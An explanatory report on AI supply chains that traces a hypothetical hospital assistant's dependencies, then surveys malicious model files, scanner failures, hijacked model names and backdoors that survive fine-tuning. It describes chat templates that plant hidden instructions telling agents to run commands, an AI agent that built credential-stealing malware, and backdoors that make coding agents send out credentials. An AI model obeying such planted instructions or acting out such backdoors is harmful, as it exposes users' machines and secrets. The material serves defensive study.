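# Dependencies on shared models, data and services in AI supply chains, and the limits of evaluation by one organisation

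## What is an AI supply chain and who takes part in it?

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations, models, datasets, software and services that together produce and run an AI system. Few companies that sell an AI product build all of it. Most start from a model that another company trained, run it with software that outside developers maintain, and connect it to services that other companies run. A component is any part that a system takes from elsewhere. Those who supply a component are upstream of those who build on it or use the result, who are downstream. As used here, the term excludes the supply chains for chips, energy and minerals.

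Ordinary software has been built from shared components for decades. AI adds components whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading them, and new ways of making one component from another.

Cen (2025), in the talk *AI Supply Chains*, named many participants: model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hardware makers, the big cloud providers, data companies such as Scale AI and Databricks, platforms such as Hugging Face, and the many firms that build applications for healthcare, insurance and education. Analysts have charted these companies since 2012. Cen argued that the charts show who the companies are and what they sell, but mostly leave out who depends on whom. Those dependencies are easier to see in a single product.

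### A hospital's assistant, from web crawl to patient

In a hypothetical example, a hospital puts a question-answering assistant on its website. A patient due for a knee operation asks whether they can take ibuprofen the night before, and the assistant replies with an answer and a link to the hospital's own leaflet. More than a dozen organisations contributed to that answer, and most of them have never heard of the hospital.

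The oldest material in the assistant is web text. A non-profit group or a company runs a crawler, a program that copies billions of web pages. A dataset builder then filters the copies, removes duplicates and publishes the rest. Other data comes from annotators, whom a contractor pays to write sample answers or mark the better of two. Both kinds of data can change without the people downstream noticing, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). A crawl operator may change how it removes duplicates without issuing a new version number. An annotated dataset depends on the instruction sheet, who the annotators were and how their supervisors settled disagreements.

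A model developer trains a base model on text from the web. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in small steps until the model predicts text well. The weights determine what the trained model does. Further training on annotators' rankings of answers steers the model towards answers that people prefer. Training from scratch costs so much that few organisations do it. Everyone else works from weights that a developer has published, or rents the use of a model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program sends requests to another. A renting customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, but never holds the weights.

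In the hospital's case, the developer has published the weights on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models and datasets. Others then use them to make derived models, which are models made from other models. A medical software firm downloads the base model and continues its training on a smaller set of medical questions and answers. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the weights. The firm then merges the result with a Spanish-language version that a university group had fine-tuned from the same base. Merging combines sets of weights by arithmetic, for instance by averaging them, with no new training. Next, a volunteer quantises the merged model, which means storing each weight at lower precision, so that the file fits on a cheaper machine. Quantisation can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need exact numbers, such as an assistant's answers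 about doses.

The vendor that sells the assistant to the hospital picks the volunteer's copy. To get short answers in plain language, the vendor trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights that loads on top of the model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The adapter is made for the exact version the vendor trained it on, and its effect on any other version is unpredictable. The vendor also adds a filter, a small model that screens each answer before the patient sees it. The filter's maker created it by distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Here the teacher is a commercial model from yet another company.

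The vendor needs conventional software to turn weights into a service. An inference engine such as vLLM loads the weights and generates text. An orchestration framework such as LangChain controls what goes to the model and in what order. The vendor's engineers download both from a package registry, a public store of ready-made software such as PyPI for Python. Each package lists the other packages it needs, and the installation program downloads those too, along with any packages they need in turn. A component that enters a system only because another component needs it is called a transitive dependency. The vendor runs all of this on machines rented from a cloud provider.

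The base model's developer never had the hospital's leaflets, so the vendor adds retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. To prepare for this, the vendor cuts the leaflets into passages, and a separate embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The stored lists form the document index. If the vendor later replaces the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the search still returns passages, but they are less relevant, and no error message appears. This kind of undeclared reliance of one component on exactly how another behaves is called a behavioural coupling. The adapter's reliance on one version of the model is another example.

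Ibuprofen can interact with other medicines, so the assistant also needs an agent tool, which is an outside function or service that a model can call by writing a structured request. Here the tool is a company's drug-interaction database, which the assistant reaches through the company's API. After the database returns a result, the model drafts a reply, and the filter passes, alters or blocks it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that such filters can make a deployed system behave quite differently from the same model tested alone.

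The vendor also logs the question, the answer and whether the patient clicked "helpful". It may use these logs to train the next version, which would make the patient a supplier of data.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to make a system do what its operator does not allow. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so the vendor can check that the file it received is the one the volunteer published. To make a digital signature, the publisher combines the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The vendor cannot use either technique to find out what the volunteer did to the weights before publishing them.

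The hospital signs one contract, with the vendor, and much of the supply chain behind it is hard for an outsider to trace. Cen's group at Stanford tried to map dependencies between AI companies from public sources (company filings, press releases, papers and news reports), but confidentiality clauses hid many of them. Companies also described the same relationship differently in a press release and in a filing to the US securities regulator. For organisations like the hospital, Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, proposed a classification of data sources, models, agents and services that people without much AI expertise can use to list what they depend on. Machine-readable versions of such an inventory, called bills of materials, already exist for software, but both kinds of inventory can include only what suppliers disclose.

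### Readable parts and trained parts

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the contents of the chain into two classes, symbolic and trained. They call code, prompts and configuration files symbolic because someone wrote them and an engineer can infer what they do by inspecting them. Models, including adapters and all derived models, are trained. Their behaviour depends on learned numbers, and an engineer cannot infer it by inspection alone.

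Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the assistant declines to give doses for children. An engineer can read the prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every question, to see whether it tells the model to decline. To find out whether the model follows that instruction, she has to run it on many questions and check the answers. If the prompt changes, she can compare the two versions and see which words are different. Comparing a new quantised file from the volunteer with the old one would show her little more than that millions of numbers are different.

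The distinction is less clear for prompts than for code. A prompt is plain text, but its effect depends on the trained model that receives it, and wording that works well with one model may fail with another. Prompts and code may also go unread even though they are readable, which matters when there is a lot of both.

An outsider also cannot check a supplier's model by retraining it, because two training runs with the same data and procedure produce different weights. Ordinary software can be checked by rebuilding it, since a programmer who takes suitable care can compile the same source code twice and get identical files. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute four gaps in current practice to this difference. The gaps are in verifying, versioning, observing and tracing AI components.

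### The dependency graph and the lineage graph

Engineers can draw the hospital's assistant in two ways, and the drawings look quite different.

A dependency graph shows which components use which others. The assistant is at the top, with arrows to the orchestration framework, the inference engine, the filter, the document index and the drug-interaction service. More arrows run from the inference engine to the packages it needs, and from those packages to the ones they need. The adapter points to the quantised model, and the index points to the embedding model. Cesarano and Monperrus include only software projects in their version of this graph, but the assistant would also fail without its weights or its outside service.

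Lineage is the record of which models and data something came from and what others have made from it. A lineage graph shows this record as arrows. In this example, the first arrow represents training and leads from the web crawl to the base model. Arrows then lead from the base model to the medical and Spanish versions, and from both of those to the merged model. From there, quantisation leads to the volunteer's copy, and the vendor's training leads to the adapter.

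| Component | Does the assistant need it to run? | Is it in the lineage of the answering model? |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl and annotators' rankings | No | Yes |
| Original base model | No, the quantised copy stands in for it | Yes |
| University's Spanish version | No | Yes |
| Quantised copy and adapter | Yes | Yes |
| Inference engine and its packages | Yes | No |
| Embedding model and document index | Yes | No |
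| Drug-interaction service | Yes | No |
| Commercial model that taught the filter | No | No, it is in the filter's lineage |

If the university deletes its model, the assistant keeps working, and whatever the Spanish version contributed to the weights, good or bad, stays in them. If the drug-interaction service goes down, the assistant loses a function within seconds, yet the service would not appear in any lineage record. A complete list of one kind of dependency therefore cannot replace a list of the other.

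An installation program has to work out a package's dependencies for the software to start, so it produces a list of them as a by-product. People have to write lineage down, and nothing stops working if they don't. Cesarano and Monperrus found that current tools capture lineage only in part.

### How much software stands behind a system

To measure the size of the software side, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system of 48 open-source projects. They first listed the jobs that software has to do in an AI system, such as scheduling training runs, storing document vectors or keeping a register of models. For each job they collected candidate projects, using a language model to propose names and references. They kept a project only when a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog or a paper about a working system, documented its use in production. They then checked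 that every job had at least one project, and fixed each project at one released version.

The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 packages as dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the packages that those packages need in turn, brings the list to 11,508 and adds 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. For every line in the projects an operator selects, the operator also takes on nearly four lines from packages it did not select. Of the 82.6 million lines in the selected projects, 51 million belong to the containers, build systems and monitoring that data collection, training and serving all depend on.

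As an estimate for any real product, the total is too low in some respects and too high in others. It is too low because the researchers followed indirect dependencies only where a package manager could resolve them, so for C and C++ projects they recorded only direct dependencies. They also left out closed software, model weights, datasets and any dependency that no package list declares, such as a program's reliance on the graphics-card driver. The total is too high because a hospital's vendor is unlikely to run all 48 projects, and a product may use only one of the thousands of functions in an installed package. Starting from a language model's suggestions probably also favoured well-known projects. Cesarano and Monperrus call their selection representative but do not claim that it is exhaustive. The ratio of four to one seems more reliable than the total. If anything it is too low, because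 the missing C and C++ dependencies would all count as unselected.

### How many models there are, and how they are related

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) put the number at a little over 300,000 in August 2023. The hub also holds about a million datasets. Software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026, according to the company's autumn survey, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). More than 200,000 companies rely on the hub to deploy AI, according to the chipmaker Nvidia, which announced a $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face in September 2026 and promised to keep it open to all, as Yildirim reported in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (2026).

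Most of the three million models on Hugging Face have few downstream users. An earlier Hugging Face survey, covered by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The hub had 2.96 million models at the time, so that 1.5% was about 44,000 repositories.

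Many models are derived from other models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, took a snapshot of 1.86 million models and linked each one to the parent declared on its page. One of IBM's Granite models heads a family of 147. Its eighteen children are five fine-tuned models and thirteen quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants, which extend the family to five generations. Some other families on the hub extend to nearly 40 generations. Quantised copies and adapters seldom have children, and merged models like the one in the hospital's assistant are much rarer than the other kinds.

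A parent model's card, the page that describes what the model is for and how it performs, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. The licence changed in roughly 15% of the parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, usually from restrictive terms to permissive ones, possibly in breach of the original developer's terms. The hospital's vendor, which took its model from a volunteer three steps removed from the base, would be working from a sparse description and perhaps the wrong licence.

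Laufer and colleagues also found that models derived from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. They compared labels and model cards but did not examine the weights, so the finding is not evidence of how similarly the models behave.

People quickly publish altered copies of popular models, and a copy can be downloaded more often than the original. In late October the hub listed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a new model from a Chinese developer, and 1.38 million for a compressed build of it from another account. A third account offered a version labelled "uncensored". Developers also adapt models from other countries. 华尔街见闻 reported that most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

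Nobody knows how large these families are. Laufer and colleagues could link only models whose makers had declared a parent, and they treated different sizes of the same developer's model as separate families, so their family trees miss some related models. Counts differ for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with about 200 more arriving each day, in a passage that Constellation Research quoted. By the end of November Hugging Face's figure had passed 170,000, which fits that pace. Alibaba put the number above 300,000 in an August statement that Fortune (2026) reported. The two companies presumably count different things. As long as uploaders can choose whether to name a model's parent, there is no register that could show which count is more accurate.

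## How does malicious code spread through shared model files?

The hospital's vendor loads the volunteer's model by running a program that reads the downloaded file and rebuilds the model in memory. Some file formats let the file's maker include instructions that run during loading. Those instructions get the same access as the program that loads them, so on the vendor's machine they could read passwords, copy patients' questions or install more software. Model repositories also hold scripts and templates, which can do harm even if the weights are only numbers.

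### Formats that run instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Some instructions create lists or fill in numbers, while others fetch a function from the software on the machine and call it with values from the file. Legitimate models need such calls to reassemble their layers. An attacker can use the same kind of call to run an operating-system command, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

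In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) call such formats code-based. The alternative is a data-based format, which has a fixed layout and holds no instructions for rebuilding the model. Examples include Safetensors and GGUF, the usual format for models that people run on their own computers.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM had published some of these files, and the most popular one had 7.2 million downloads a month. Nearly all pickle files are harmless, but anyone who opens one without restrictions is trusting whoever uploaded it.

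Software that loads model files can reduce the need to trust them by allowing only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the framework behind most of these files, has done this by default since version 2.6. However, the restriction also stops some harmless models from loading. PickleBall, a research tool that works in a similar way, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, including 36 from YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Users can switch the restriction off when a model fails to load.

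A repository can also include its own loading scripts. The model's configuration file names them, and the loading library runs them if the user has turned on a setting called trust_remote_code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog described a repository disguised as a fine-tuned Llama model. Its scripts stole passwords and access keys, and two pickle files contained the same code as a second means of attack. An AI agent had built it for someone whom JFrog could not identify. The code first ran on the agent's own machine, fourteen seconds after the upload, and published the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a model with scripts but no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it.

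### What data-based formats leave open

A chat model needs its input in a particular layout, with markers that show who wrote each message. A chat template is a small program that puts the conversation into that layout before every reply. GGUF files contain the template, while models in Safetensors or PyTorch formats usually have it in a separate file beside the weights.

A template can add any text to the conversation, including instructions that never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this attack in July 2025. It also warned that an uploader could show a clean template on the model's page while the file people download contains a different one.

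Most programs process templates in a restricted environment, so a template can rarely run an operating-system command by itself. Some inference servers lack that restriction. With the restriction in place, the attack works only if the model follows the added text and an agent or a person then runs the command the model produces.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains another weakness of GGUF. The start of the file specifies where the weights begin and end, and loading programs ignore any data after the weights. An attacker can append a complete program there without changing how the model behaves. The Safetensors loader rejects files with such extra data.

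| Where the harmful part is | What sets it off | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Loading the model | A restricted loader or a data-based format |
| Script in the repository | Loading with trust_remote_code on | Leaving the setting off |
| Chat template | Any prompt, or one with a chosen phrase | Using a template that someone has reviewed |
| Program appended to a GGUF file | A separate command that extracts and starts it | Rebuilding the file without the extra data |

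Switching to Safetensors therefore blocks pickle code and appended programs, but not malicious scripts or templates. No file format protects against a backdoor trained into the model's weights.

### Why scanners disagree

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository and shows the result as a badge, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Its model pages combine results from several tools, including the antivirus program ClamAV, the pickle checker PickleScan, and scanners from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. These tools often give conflicting results.

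Many pickle scanners work from lists of function names. A scanner with a list of dangerous functions misses any that its makers did not think of. The security company ReversingLabs pointed to research by Checkmarx, which had found functions that could run code but were missing from PickleScan's list. A scanner with a list of approved functions can wrongly flag harmless models, because they use many functions that are not on the list. Some functions appear in both attacks and ordinary models, so a function's name alone is not enough to identify a malicious file.

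Qin and colleagues tested three scanners. Their test files included 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and 21 that it had labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 706 by hand and found nothing malicious. PickleScan raised a false alarm on 25.4% of the harmless files it could read. Fickling, which has a short list of approved functions, raised one on 99.6%. ModelScan, made by Protect AI, had a false-alarm rate of 4.2% but could not scan about 30% of the files.

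All 21 "unsafe" labels were therefore false alarms. No other files had that label among the 8,859 that Hugging Face had scanned in popular repositories, and most of the 21 were fine-tuned YOLO models. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those scanned, were labelled "caution", which is little help in deciding whether to load them.

The same scanners also missed real attacks. Qin and colleagues tried seven files built to exploit differences between how a scanner and a machine-learning framework look for pickle data inside an archive. The framework finds the data and runs it, but none of the three scanners could scan it. ModelScan finished scanning two other attack files and reported no problem with either.

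A damaged model file can still run malicious code, and scanners can miss it. In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two malicious models whose pickle data was broken. Python runs the instructions in a pickle in order, so harmful ones near the start take effect before Python reaches the damage. Protect AI's scanner and ClamAV found no problem with the file described in heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform*, and PickleScan apparently did not recognise it as a pickle.

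Scanning of formats other than pickle is patchy. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli found that Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in unsafe formats, mainly because it checked only for pickle. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues later uploaded attack files to the hub for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Two were in a format called skops, which none of the hub's scanners supported, and the hub labelled both "Safe". The hub also displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, so a false alarm from one tool was enough to get harmless Keras models labelled "Unsafe".

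The hub's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), and many chat models are larger than that.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. It finds the pickle data the same way the framework does and works through the instructions without executing the risky ones. It then uses a language model to classify the risky instructions, given their context, as part of normal loading or not. In tests, DITTO detected all 92 malicious files and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The same team assembled the test files, which include the attack type that DITTO was designed to catch, so results on unfamiliar attacks may be worse. At the same false alarm rate, a scan of the 9,544 files in popular repositories would produce about 67 false alarms, so most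 warnings would still be wrong if only a handful of those files were malicious.

### Where flagged models end up

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how widely people use models that a scanner has flagged. They started from Protect AI's public database, which listed 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models in January 2026. The flags covered code that runs when a model loads, unsafe operations that run while it is in use, and backdoors built into its structure. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name, then used Hugging Face's data to find derived models and Spaces, which are applications hosted on the hub.

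| Where the models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derived models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

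Nguyen and colleagues' main example is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a model that classifies text as positive or negative in tone. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and Protect AI had flagged it for code that could run when someone opens its pickle file. They found 594 references to the model in 449 code repositories. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, an open-source automation tool, whose developers also package its code as containers, which are software packages ready to run on a server. The model also appeared in 82 hosted applications.

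Other people had made 24 models derived from the original, with 11,925 downloads in total. Four had moved to Safetensors, and the rest had kept the older format. Scanners had not checked most of them, but several had warnings about their pickle contents.

The derived models may be less dangerous than this suggests. Fine-tuning normally writes a new file from the weights in memory, so an instruction hidden in the parent's pickle file would run on the machine used for fine-tuning but would not usually end up in the new file. That may be one reason only 43 of the 419 derived models were themselves flagged, although missing scans could be another. A flaw in the weights, however, can pass into the derived model.

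The study measured possible exposure and found no evidence that anyone had been attacked. A program can name a model without ever loading it. The flagged model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests.

Nguyen and colleagues also relied on the scanner's labels, some of which are probably wrong. Of the 419 derived models, 100 come from Ultralytics/YOLO11, and most of the 21 harmless files that Qin and colleagues found under Hugging Face's "unsafe" label were fine-tuned YOLO models. On the other hand, the search missed some real use because it could not cover private code or programs that assemble a model's name while running.

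The researchers analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories to see how programs load these models. They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model by a route relevant to the flaw, and in 553 of them the code met the conditions for the flaw to take effect. The share is so high partly because they had already limited the search to frameworks in which the flaws could operate.

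Of the 553, 533 involved code that runs on loading. In 272 of those, the programmer had used a function with no protective setting. In the other 261, the programmer had left out or switched off an available setting. Some of that code is safer than the count implies, because the 261 include calls that don't mention PyTorch's restriction, which applies anyway in version 2.6 or later. Another 48 places explicitly allowed scripts from the repository to run.

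None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's hash or origin. Programmers can get automatic warnings when a Python or JavaScript package they depend on has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found no comparable system for models, so a warning on a model's page may never reach someone whose program downloads the model by name.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

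On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, a security researcher at the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The report's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but its text cautions that the number of downloads is not the number of people, and the number of infected machines is unknown.

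An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, which made up 1,946 of the downloads. Both had a Windows program for spying and remote control appended after the weights. The chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran that command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. Mir2k had uploaded the models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, and changed the templates only on the day of the scan. The account had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected soon.

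The other account, timdedid, had published three models whose templates added a false system instruction when the user's message contained the words "What is". The instruction told any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Loading any of the five models did nothing by itself. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

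The scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories covered as 226,310, or about one malicious repository in 45,000. The tool that Düzgün released with the report looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files, but not for malicious pickle files, repository scripts or behaviour learned in training. A template with subtler instructions, such as to recommend a particular product, would also be harder to tell from a legitimate one.

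The count also covers only a single point in time, and it leaves out repositories that Hugging Face had already disabled, including 13 connected with the AI agent's attack two days earlier.

Protect AI's totals are far higher. The Next Web (2026) reported that it had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. Calling a model suspicious is a much weaker finding than calling it malicious, as the YOLO models show. The two results suggest that models able to run code are common and that proven attacks, at least of the kind Düzgün looked for, are rare. But a rare attack can still reach many people if its repository looks like a well-known one.

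### False identities on model hubs

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. It imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine release from OpenAI, and copied its model card almost word for word. Unlike the original, the copied card included instructions to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, that script installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer identified the repository on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

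Users ran the script themselves, so a safer file format would not have helped. Scanning the repository could not have revealed the whole attack either, because the script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, where the attacker could replace them without changing the repository.

The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The number of real users who ran the script is unknown, but the case shows that popularity on a hub is poor evidence of safety. HiddenLayer also found six repositories, uploaded two weeks earlier under another account, with nearly the same script.

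An attacker can also take over the name of a genuine model. Programs usually request a model by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that after an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Programs that still requested the original would then download the replacement.

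In the simplest case, the original model disappears and programs that need it fail, which gives their owners a chance to notice. The takeover is harder to spot if the organisation first transfers its models to another account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If the organisation then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs load the attacker's model instead, and users may see no interruption.

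Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face whose original accounts no longer existed. For each test, the researchers registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model with code that connected back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them, then removed the code. On Vertex AI, that environment was a container with limited permissions. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

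After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking those models from deployment. The risk still existed when Saraf and Balassiano published in September 2025. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, a researcher at the software company Sonatype explained that package registries have faced the same attack for years, and that some use placeholder packages to stop others from reusing abandoned names.

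Developers can protect themselves by requesting one exact version of a model, which Hugging Face identifies by a code, or by keeping their own copy. Either would also have stopped Mir2k's later template from reaching someone who had chosen the first version, though the first version already contained the hidden program. A fixed version is only as safe as it was when the developer chose it. The developer would need something more, such as a signature, to confirm who published it.

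### What hubs do after a discovery

When a scan marks a file as unsafe, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. An honest publisher can then fix a mistake, but an attacker has no reason to comply. In confirmed attacks, Hugging Face disables the repositories itself. It disabled all 13 linked to the AI agent on the day they appeared, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Hugging Face also took down the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer's report.

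KIberblick found that Hugging Face had disabled all five models from the November scan by 29 November, a week after Mir2k's first upload. On the same day, a file with the same hash as timdedid's was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

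## Which flaws do derived models inherit from the weights they start from?

A safer file format does not remove flaws that a model learned in training. One such flaw is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The weights behind the hospital's assistant went through fine-tuning, merging and quantisation before the vendor added an adapter. Each step changes or adds to the weights in a different way, so a flaw can survive one step and disappear in the next.

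### BadNets and the stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on US traffic signs and planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data with pictures of signs that had a small sticker and a wrong label. The model classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have accepted it. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. A real Post-it note on a stop sign near the researchers' office also triggered the backdoor.

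Gu and colleagues then adapted such a model to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. They kept the early layers, which detect edges and shapes, and retrained the last three from scratch on clean pictures. The Swedish model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. For a Swedish model built from an untampered original, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker alone explains little of the drop.

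The sticker had much less effect on the derived model than on a US model trained to misread every kind of sign, where it had cut accuracy to 1.3%. Some units in the early layers still responded only to the sticker, but the new final layers had not been trained to turn that signal into a particular wrong answer. When the researchers amplified the signal twentyfold before passing the model on, accuracy with the sticker fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful customer might notice.

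### Fine-tuning and adapters

If the trigger for a hidden behaviour never appears in the fine-tuning examples, fine-tuning does not directly reward or penalise that behaviour and can change it only as a side effect.

Let L be the model's error at the backdoor task, so that a low L means a working backdoor. Let g be the gradient of L, the direction in weight space in which L rises fastest, and let c be the same gradient for the customer's clean data. A training step of size η moves the weights by −ηc, which changes L approximately as follows:

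L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g · c)

Whether a backdoor survives clean training depends on how strong it was at the start and on how its gradient lines up with the gradient of the new data. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, has almost no effect if they are at right angles, and strengthens the backdoor if they point in similar directions.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used this analysis to study three Qwen coding models. The trigger, a comment in the code the agent was reading, made the agent send a file of credentials to an outsider. At first this worked on all 100 test inputs. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of clean, successful work, and afterwards applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces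 the attempts that succeed. They repeated the experiment with backdoors they had strengthened before the clean training.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
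| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

With 100 test inputs, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so reinforcement learning neither removed the backdoors nor clearly strengthened them in these tests. At a 7% success rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The backdoored version of the largest model solved 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the clean original solved 33.7%, so a developer who knew the original's score would have seen that something was wrong.

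Other experiments also found that backdoors partly survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggers a backdoor that makes the model reveal its standing instructions. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean original, so the customer's own accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning.

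Training designed to remove backdoors works better than ordinary customer training, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in a Qwen model and then trained the model to ignore that trigger. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the old trigger still worked at least partly or now set off the new behaviour. Training away the second backdoor then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed scores. Traces of the old trigger remained visible inside the model, and the method was less reliable against several backdoors planted together.

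An adapter leaves more of the original in place than full fine-tuning does. In the most common kind, LoRA, software computes each adapted block of weights W from the original block W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, LoRA training changes only two small matrices, B and A, which form an adapter. The rank r sets the adapter's size, and α scales its effect. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 adapter adds about 65,000 weights to the block's nearly 17 million.

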